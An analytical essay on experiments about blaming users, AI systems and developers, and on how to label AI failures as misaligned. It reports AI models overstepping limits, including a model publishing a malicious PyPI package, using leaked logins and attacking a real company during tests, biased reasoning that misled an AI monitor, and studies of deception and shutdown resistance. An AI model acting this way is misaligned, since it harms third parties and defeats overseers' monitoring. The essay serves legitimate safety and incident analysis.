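In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the ordered theft, Henry tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank. This is misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In the open request, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that hacking the bank is the best way. In the power-seeking version, Henry asks for nothing but tells the AI about his political plans and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to steal some.

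The open request and the power-seeking version both describe misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or means that its makers and users did not intend. In the open request, Henry sets the goal and the AI chooses only the means.

Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how foreseeable the loss was to each.

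| Version | Blame, user | Blame, AI | Cause, user | Cause, AI | Foreseeable to user | Foreseeable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| Open request | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| Power-seeking | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

People blamed Henry more when he ordered the theft, and they blamed the AI more when it chose to steal. In the first experiment, 50 people read only the open request and gave similar blame ratings (45 for Henry and 78 for the AI).

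People blamed an AI that sought power, a goal it had chosen itself, no more than one that chose a criminal way to do what its user had asked. With just over 50 people per version, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 11 points in either direction, but that is still far less than the 26-point difference between the AI that followed an order and the AI that chose the theft.

Henry's score of 49 in the power-seeking version is surprisingly high, since he only talked about his plans. Some participants may not have believed him, because he had a motive for the theft and the story's account of the conversation is his own court testimony. Participants who suspected him would have had less reason to blame the AI, so the results could understate any extra blame it received for seeking power.

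The ordered-theft and open-request stories differ in how they portray Henry as well as in how much freedom the AI has. Only the ordered-theft story calls him "malicious" and has him set out to commit a crime, so his drop from 87 to 50 is weak evidence about AI. The AI's rise from 47 to 74 is better evidence, because the AI hacks the same bank in both stories.

Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without Henry, and how likely it would have been without the AI. For the ordered theft, the answers were almost the same (23 and 21 out of 100). People therefore thought the theft depended about equally on Henry and the AI, but they still gave Henry 40 points more blame.

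### The same theft with the roles swapped

In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Henry robbed the bank. In the version given to some of the 160 participants, a "rogue" AI ordered him to break into the accounts. In the version given to the others, the AI told him to make money quickly and he came up with the theft himself. In both versions, the money was for the AI's own political campaign. The table combines the blame ratings with those from the second experiment.

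| Story | Whoever gave the instruction | Whoever robbed the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to steal | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders human to steal | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks AI for money | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks human for money | 26 | 94 |

When a thief was told only to make money and chose to rob a bank, a human thief received 94 points of blame and an AI thief 74, a difference of 20 points (*d* = 0.94). When the thief was ordered to steal, the human received 87 points and the AI 47, which doubled the difference to 40. The order therefore reduced blame by about 26 points for the AI but only 7 for the human. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives *p* ≈ 0.002 for the difference between these reductions.

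People seem to accept following orders as a much better excuse for an AI than for a person, who could have refused. The scale may exaggerate this a little, because a rating of 94 is so close to the maximum that it may hide some of the difference between a human who chose the theft and one who obeyed an order.

Participants also blamed a human who asked for money more than an AI that did. Henry got 50 points for asking an AI, while the AI got 26 for asking Henry. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human thief could easily have had the idea without any AI, so the AI's prompting matters less. Another possibility is that a vague request seems more careless when made to a powerful machine than to an adult who knows that robbing banks is illegal. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

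People judged the human thief and the AI thief in separate studies, so the comparison is not properly randomized. Those who judged the human thief were also older, with an average age of 45 compared with 38. Age seems unlikely to explain a 20-point difference, but randomly assigning each person to one of the four stories in a single study would have settled the question.

People don't always blame a human more than an AI for the same conduct. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people the same four questions about a story in which a patient self-harms a few hours after talking to an AI or human therapist. People blamed the AI and the human about equally, whether the therapist had been caring, had followed a script or had been cold. Each version had only about 50 readers and the statistical test was strict, so the study would probably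 have missed a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, but it would probably have found one as large as the difference between the two bank robbers.

Meier and colleagues likewise found that breaking a norm raised blame equally for humans and machines. The results may differ because the bank robber commits a deliberate crime, whereas the cold therapist does a job badly. Blame for humans and machines may differ more when the act is deliberate than when it is incompetent, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

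### Adding a careless developer

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In the ordered-theft version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the open-request version, the developer had done too little security testing, which experts said could have predicted the failure. Henry also left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

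| Blame | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft, no developer | 87 | 47 | – |
| Ordered theft, with developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Open request, no developer | 50 | 74 | – |
| Open request, with developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the ordered theft, people gave the developer 78 points without taking any from Henry or the AI. They could do this because they rated each party separately, whereas the mock jurors had to divide 100%.

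In the open request, blame for Henry fell by 13 points (*p* = 0.044), while blame for the AI fell by 5, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI. Their analysis doesn't support this, because the two falls did not differ significantly.

The conclusion also depends on which earlier experiment serves as the baseline. Carro and Lagnado used the second, whose story has a passage about Henry's political campaign. The first experiment's story is a closer match to the developer story because neither has that passage. Compared with the first experiment, Henry's blame fell from 45 to 36 (*p* ≈ 0.17) and the AI's from 78 to 68 (*p* ≈ 0.04), which reverses the pattern. With the two baselines combined, Henry's blame fell by about 11 points and the AI's by about 7.

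Most likely, the developer drew some blame away from both. This would fit the trade-off that Meier and colleagues found between blaming one party and blaming the other. It fits less well with *In the loop, out of sync*, where participants held the designers of a hospital system more responsible when it was badly designed, but held the nurse and the AI just as responsible as before. The effect on Henry may also be larger than it looks, since leaving the AI unattended should have increased the blame he received.

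People blamed the developer about as much for skipping tests (82) as for ignoring their results (78), even though they thought the harm was more foreseeable to the developer that had seen the results (81 against 62). The Path Model can explain this, because a company with a duty to test can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know. However, the comparison is confounded, because the developer that ignored its results appeared alongside a malicious user who may have looked worse.

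Carro and Lagnado say these ratings conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for what an autonomous system does. People readily blamed the developer, but the stories gave the developer an obvious failing. A fairer test would include a developer that had done every reasonable check.

### Splitting the AI in two

Many AI agents combine a language model, which interprets a request and plans the steps, with software that carries them out. In the fifth experiment, 160 people read a story that included this explanation and rated blame for the language model and the "agentic tool" separately. For the ordered theft, Henry got 93 points of blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50, much as before. For the open request, Henry got 28, the language model 70 and the tool 79.

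Henry's rating of 28 is well below his ratings in both the first experiment (45) and the second (50), so the drop appears whichever one is used as the baseline. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over more components and have less left for the user. But neither component got much less blame than the undivided AI, so people weren't dividing a fixed amount. The explanation of how agents work may instead have made Henry's three-word request look like a small part of what happened.

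Carro and Lagnado also report that participants saw the AI as less of a cause of the theft when it was split into two parts (69 against 80). They describe 69 as the average of the two parts' scores, but it is the language model's score alone. The average is 73.5, so the true drop is smaller than the one they report.

In the open request, people blamed the tool more than the language model (*p* = 0.039), although the language model had planned the theft and directed the tool to carry it out. If people mainly blamed whichever part made the decision, one would expect them to blame the language model more. The wording may explain the result, since the story calls only the tool "agentic" and says that it acted "autonomously".

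### Closeness, broken norms and autonomy

Carro and Lagnado consider several reasons why people might pick out one party in a chain of events, including that party's closeness to the harm. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) tested this with a story about two humans. Adam hires Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Ninety people gave Ben 91 points of blame and Adam 83. In another study, some people read that Veronica survived with a damaged leg and later died in a fall that the injury caused. They held the two men about equally responsible.

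Closeness matters less when the person giving the orders wants the harm. In a third study, Cheung and colleagues varied what each man intended. When Adam wanted Veronica dead, he and Ben got the same blame (92 each). When Adam only wanted her roughed up, he got 85 and Ben got 94. The ordered bank theft is like the first case, because Henry clearly wants the accounts hacked. If people judged the AI as they judge a hired attacker, it should have got about as much blame as Henry, but it got 40 points less.

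People may also give less weight to closeness to the harm when the closest party is an AI. In the therapy study by Qiao and colleagues, 19.6% of explanations about human therapists mentioned how directly someone had contributed to the outcome, compared with 8.0% of those about AI therapists.

People also consider who broke a norm, and this can matter more than the order of events. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) asked people about Alice and Zoe, two employees whose computer sends an empty email if both are logged in at once. When Alice logged in first and Zoe half an hour later, 40% named Zoe alone as the cause and 42.5% named both. The effect of timing nearly disappeared when the earlier employee had broken a company rule and the later one had not. Unlike Henry and the AI, though, Alice and Zoe acted independently.

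Broken norms and closeness to the harm both predict that people will blame the AI for the open request, because the AI acts last and is the only one to break the law. Neither predicts the result for the ordered theft, where people blame Henry far more than the AI even though both do something wrong and the AI is closer to the harm.

Autonomy explains the ordered theft better. If people think an AI can't refuse an order, they have a reason to excuse it that doesn't apply to a human. An earlier study of robots, described by NC State, is consistent with this. People usually blamed the robot when they read that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. But more autonomy doesn't always bring more blame, since the AI that chose its own goal didn't get more than the one that chose only the means. Blame may depend only on whether the AI was free to choose the theft.

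Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how autonomous the AI seemed. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did, in one of the four studies of loan teams in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. The 602 participants in that study read about a bank employee who worked with either an AI system or another employee, and whose team made a mistake that nobody could trace to either member. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. They gave the employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI and about 53 when the partner was human. The pattern was similar in a later study where participants imagined being the employee themselves: they took 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human one.

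Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility, whereas ratings of the partner's mind in the later study did not reliably account for any. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people care more about what an AI is free to do than about its mental abilities. But the comparison favors autonomy, because the autonomy questions used sliders that compared the two team members, as the responsibility questions did, while the mind questions asked only about the partner. People also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they could have been justifying their earlier answers.

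Intent is even harder to separate from autonomy, and Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about it either. They assumed that the AI intended the theft even when it was following orders, but they acknowledge that this is open to question. A user who orders a theft might be testing the AI's safety, for example, and the AI might know this. In the open request, the narrator says that the AI weighed its options and decided to hack the bank, and in the power-seeking version the narrator also explains what the AI had come to value. Everyone who rated these two AIs' blame had therefore just read, as fact, why the AI did it.

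## What the findings imply for calling an AI failure misaligned

In a real incident, nobody states what the system was pursuing, so an engineer, regulator or journalist who wants to call the failure misaligned has to work that out from logs. The experiments suggest several ways that judgment could go wrong.

### What the label claims

Calling an AI failure misaligned means claiming that it happened because the system pursued goals or used means that its makers and users did not intend. Other labels imply other causes. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. If a faulty disk garbled its commands, the failure was a malfunction. If an angry employee told it to delete the records, the failure was misuse. If an administrator connected it to the live database instead of a test copy, the failure was operator error. If a manager wrote "clear out the old records" without saying which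 ones, the cause was poor instructions. The agent was misaligned if it had enough information to tell that the company needed the records, but deleted them because that was the quickest way to finish the job.

Several of these can be true at once, and poor instructions are especially hard to separate from misalignment. In Carro and Lagnado's open request, Henry's instruction to make money quickly was vague, and the AI carried it out by committing a crime. No instruction lists everything its author doesn't want, so whether to call the failure misaligned depends on what a competent agent should have understood without being told. That resembles the questions about duty and capacity in the Path Model of Blame.

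The label also depends on whose intentions count. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which an AI's goals are misaligned if they violate laws or social norms, or if researchers otherwise consider them undesirable. An AI that robs a bank on its user's orders could be misaligned in this sense, even though it did exactly what its user intended. Two people who agree about everything in a log can therefore disagree about whether the AI was misaligned.

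### Four break-ins during testing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had to choose between such labels in 2026. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

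In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its target by publishing a malicious package that the target would install from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before it registered an account. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

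When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, on July 30, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September it called the models' conduct misaligned on two grounds. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

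Some of the best evidence for the new label doesn't depend on the models' own explanations. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and reran the model from there. With signs of a real internet added, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, as before. When the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated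 way to upload it.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model acted against the site (69% of runs before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data.

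The table shows how the facts bear on each label.

| Label | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | In one incident, the command for abandoning the task did not work | The models carried out long, coherent plans |
| Misuse | Anthropic told the models to attack a target | The intended target was fictional, and nobody wanted to harm a real one |
| Operator error | A misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet | Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that the internet was real |
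| Poor instructions | The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and did not say which systems were off limits | A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier |
| Misalignment | Mythos 5 kept going after signs of a real internet, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognized as real | One model tried to abandon its task eight times, and another stopped when it recognized a real company |

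Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The misconfiguration was therefore a necessary cause, but this doesn't rule out misalignment, since a model that stopped at the first strong sign of a real system would have done much less harm. Another case makes operator error look less like a full explanation, because the model's internet access was intentional. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

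### Who draws the line

Anthropic changed its label in about six weeks, after more analysis of the same events. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine, has long argued that such labels depend on more than the events. Many organizations try to separate honest mistakes, which staff should be able to report without fear, from negligent or reckless conduct. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2009) rejects the idea that culpability is a fixed property of the act. He argues that the critical question is who gets to draw the line, because different accounts of the same incident are always possible and lead to different remedies.

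In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, Dekker imagines a prosecutor who claims to know negligence on sight, and asks whether anyone does. *Between Culpable and Blameless* introduces a real case in which an organization, and then a prosecutor who worked for the regulator, turned a mistake into a crime. Dekker also told the Flight Safety Foundation that someone has to assign conduct to a category and therefore holds that power. This point can be extended to the interests of those who decide, since an employer, a regulator and a prosecutor may each benefit from a different account.

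This argument applies only partly to machines. Whether training made a model likely to ignore evidence is a factual question that experiments can help answer, no matter who runs them. We also have no reason to think that a model hides mistakes because it fears a prosecutor. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%), but that isn't evidence of fear. Companies, however, may well hesitate to disclose an incident that others could use against them.

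Whoever decides which failures count as misaligned also decides where to look for them. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, starting with signs of internet access. This was a sensible way to find more break-ins, but it could not find misaligned conduct in tests that left no such signs. Someone also has to decide whose intentions to use as the standard and how much carelessness is too much.

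### How the label could go wrong

The experiments described so far asked people about blame, intent or wrongness, not whether a failure was misaligned. The five distortions below are therefore inferences from those results, and some are much better supported than others.

The best-supported inference is that describing an AI as having beliefs and wishes probably makes readers more willing to call its conduct misaligned. The fertilizer stories and the 2025 study of action descriptions both suggest this. Epstein and colleagues found a related effect in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). Describing an AI system as an agent instead of a tool made it seem more humanlike and changed how people divided responsibility among the humans involved. However, their study concerned art, and people may divide responsibility for an accident differently.

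Describing an AI's actions in terms of its beliefs and intentions can also excuse it. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor, itself an AI model, would have caught the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This doesn't show that human readers would react the same way, but they face the same problem, because much of the language about beliefs and intentions in such a log comes from the system under investigation.

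Cushman found that outcomes affect blame, so severe harm probably also makes people more likely to call a failure misaligned, at least if they use "misaligned" as a term of blame. If the label describes only what a system was pursuing, the amount of damage shouldn't affect it. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. Mythos 5's conduct would have been the same if a hospital had installed the package instead. However, Stuart and Kneer's first fertilizer study found an inverse outcome effect, so it is uncertain whether severe harm makes the label more or less likely.

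When Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, it defined severity by the results. It found milder forms, such as deciding to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check, in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Grading by results is a reasonable way to set priorities, but similar reasoning could count as mild in a coding exercise and severe on the live internet.

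The evidence that human-like presentation has an effect is weaker, because it comes mainly from Joo's two small experiments. Claude has a human name and writes in the first person, and Anthropic illustrates the incidents with a small boxy robot under a glass dome. These details might make readers think of an agent with motives instead of a system with a faulty setup. But the drawings of mine robots had inconsistent effects, so a cartoon probably matters less than the wording.

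Readers' judgments may also depend on which parties an account names. This is an inference from Chen and Xie's results for engineers and Carro and Lagnado's for a careless developer. A report that names only the model could lead readers to think the model's conduct fully explains the failure.

In this case, the makers had contributed to the model's conduct as well as to the test. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the misalignment. Calling the model misaligned is consistent with this history but leaves out Anthropic's role in it.

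The labeller's stake is the most speculative of the five. Alicke's idea is that a wish to blame distorts judgment, and the stake explanation extends that idea to people with money or a reputation at risk. In most of the experiments on machines, participants had nothing to gain or lose, but real labellers often have a stake. Security companies sell containment, and McKerchar wrote *When AI doesn't know the target is real* for one of them, Sophos, the day after Anthropic's July report. McKerchar had called a similar incident at OpenAI more of a containment story than an attacker story, and thought the same lessons applied.

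Anthropic has competing interests in how the incidents are described. Calling them operational failures blames the company and its testing partner. Calling the models misaligned reflects badly on the company's product, but it supports Anthropic's argument for a coordinated approach to the pace of AI development. According to TechSpot, Anthropic has also called the incidents a "failure of operational security" while acknowledging that its models are not "perfectly aligned". The September label was probably not the most flattering one available, which is some reason to trust it. The company also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

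### Whether intent belongs in the description

AI safety researchers disagree about how readily to attribute intent to AI systems. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

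Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in evidence about AI. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker online and deceive them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website, and also did the browsing because the model couldn't. In another study, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, although the AI might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues would let researchers keep using mental terms, but ask them to speak of deception only when they can show that a system gives false information while keeping an accurate record of the truth.

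Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) were not replying to that paper, but they give the other side of the argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that it is hard to discuss strategic deception without mental terms, because a system with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior.

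Deception can be sorted into several levels. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One can test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by changing what its owner seems to believe and seeing whether the dog's behavior changes.

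Smith and colleagues admit that such tests are difficult with language models. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it usually kept that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing. In more obviously fictional scenarios, the same instruction nearly always made it drop the role. So a false statement may reflect a lie, a performance, or a change the prompt has made to what the model believes.

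The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both call for experiments that can rule out simpler explanations. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 are an example. If the model believed it had permission, evidence that it lacked permission should change its behavior, and evidence that the company was real should not. Both predictions held. Mythos 5's behavior was harder to predict from a belief that it was in a simulation. Strong evidence against that belief changed what the model said but not what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Smith and colleagues' standard therefore supports attributing a belief to Opus 4.7 more clearly than to Mythos 5. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

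### From one AI to the others

A label applied to one system can affect opinions of others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this with a story about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloads malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and does its job. In the first study, with about 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of assistants of the same kind as the culprit, and this effect did not differ reliably between chatbots and humans.

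In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about AIs and humans in general. An AI's sabotage raised the rating of how likely AIs are to act immorally from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale. A human's sabotage did not clearly change the rating of humans (4.05 and 4.15).

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. But even after reading about the AI saboteur, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs than the other participants expected from humans. Ratings of the individual culprit did not show a harsher reaction to AI either. In the first study, participants' rating of how likely the culprit was to act immorally rose more for the human (from 2.67 to 5.30) than for the chatbot (from 2.63 to 4.53), although the paper's text describes the reverse.

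The culprit in these stories always acted on purpose, so the studies can't show whether calling the event a malfunction would have protected other AIs' reputations. They suggest that people may generalize too far from one misaligned model. When Anthropic ran eight of its models through a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. Some generalization is still reasonable, because all eight models took such an action in at least some runs.

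### Checking a label

The findings suggest four checks to make before calling an AI failure misaligned, though the experiments did not test whether these checks make such labels more accurate.

One check is to imagine a human in the AI's place. Suppose a security tester has the same instructions as Mythos 5 and notices, as the model did, that a website "smells like the REAL internet". Most people would probably say that the employer should have checked the connection and that the tester should have stopped to ask. If a labeller excuses the human but not the machine, or the reverse, the labeller should have a reason for the difference.

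Comparing a model with a human in the same job sometimes reveals a relevant difference between their situations. The model that tried eight times to abandon its task had no working way to do so, whereas a human tester can usually phone a supervisor. When Anthropic gave another model a command for ending an impossible task, the model used it in every run soon after its target went offline. The comparison can also introduce bias. When the bank robbery scenario had an AI in place of the human, people accepted orders as an excuse far more readily.

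Hiding the outcome is easier, because a reviewer can read the log up to the decision to publish the package, choose a label, and only then learn who installed it. If the label changes, the reviewer should explain why the outcome matters. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a similar test for alarming stories. Researchers have given AI systems conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down, then reported that the systems resist being shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

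Reviewers can also describe the mechanism before using any mental terms. They would list the information the system received, what it did, and which changes to the information altered its actions, then consider whether "it believed" or "it wanted" adds anything. The monitor's failure in the PyPI incident supports this approach, but reviewers shouldn't ignore a model's reasoning altogether. In another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Reviewers would be safer reading the log both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if the two readings lead to different labels.

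Finally, reviewers can rate cause, intent and fault separately for each party. Whoever misconfigured the tests helped to cause the break-ins without intending them, and may or may not have been careless. Mythos 5 also helped to cause them and was clearly trying to publish the package, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was trying to harm real people. Independent ratings are better here than dividing 100% between the parties, because a larger share for one party forces a smaller share for the others.

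An experiment could also vary the label. Researchers would give three groups of reviewers the same log, headed "misalignment" for one group, "malfunction" for another and "operator error" for the third, then compare whom they blame and what remedies they propose. If Dekker is right that different accounts lead to different remedies, the heading might affect whether reviewers recommend retraining the model or securing the test environment.

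### Misalignment without blame

An engineer could object that misalignment is a technical claim about why a system behaves as it does, and that researchers can test it without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Anthropic did so when it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of tasks about respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in Mythos 5. The result identifies a likely cause and a remedy, and it would be just as useful to someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame software.

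Most of the experiments used members of the public who spent a few minutes on a short story, while investigators have logs, technical training and weeks to work. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to investigators. Some participants did know about technology, such as Friedman and Millett's computer science students and the Norwegian technology workers in Bigman and colleagues' research, and the usual patterns still appeared. But those participants were not investigating real incidents either, so the findings apply more directly to journalists, jurors and the public than to engineers with access to the model.

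The objection is right that researchers can test causes without assigning blame, but the label usually involves more than causes. "Recklessness" is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "negligent". Experiments can measure how often a model continues after a warning of a given strength, but they can't determine how strong a warning has to be before the model should stop.

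This problem is harder with Anthropic's newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated hacking tests, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic still finds this concerning because a model may not be able to tell reliably when it is in a simulation. More tests could show how often the models are wrong about that, but people would still have to decide whether a model's makers should call its actions misaligned when it is right.
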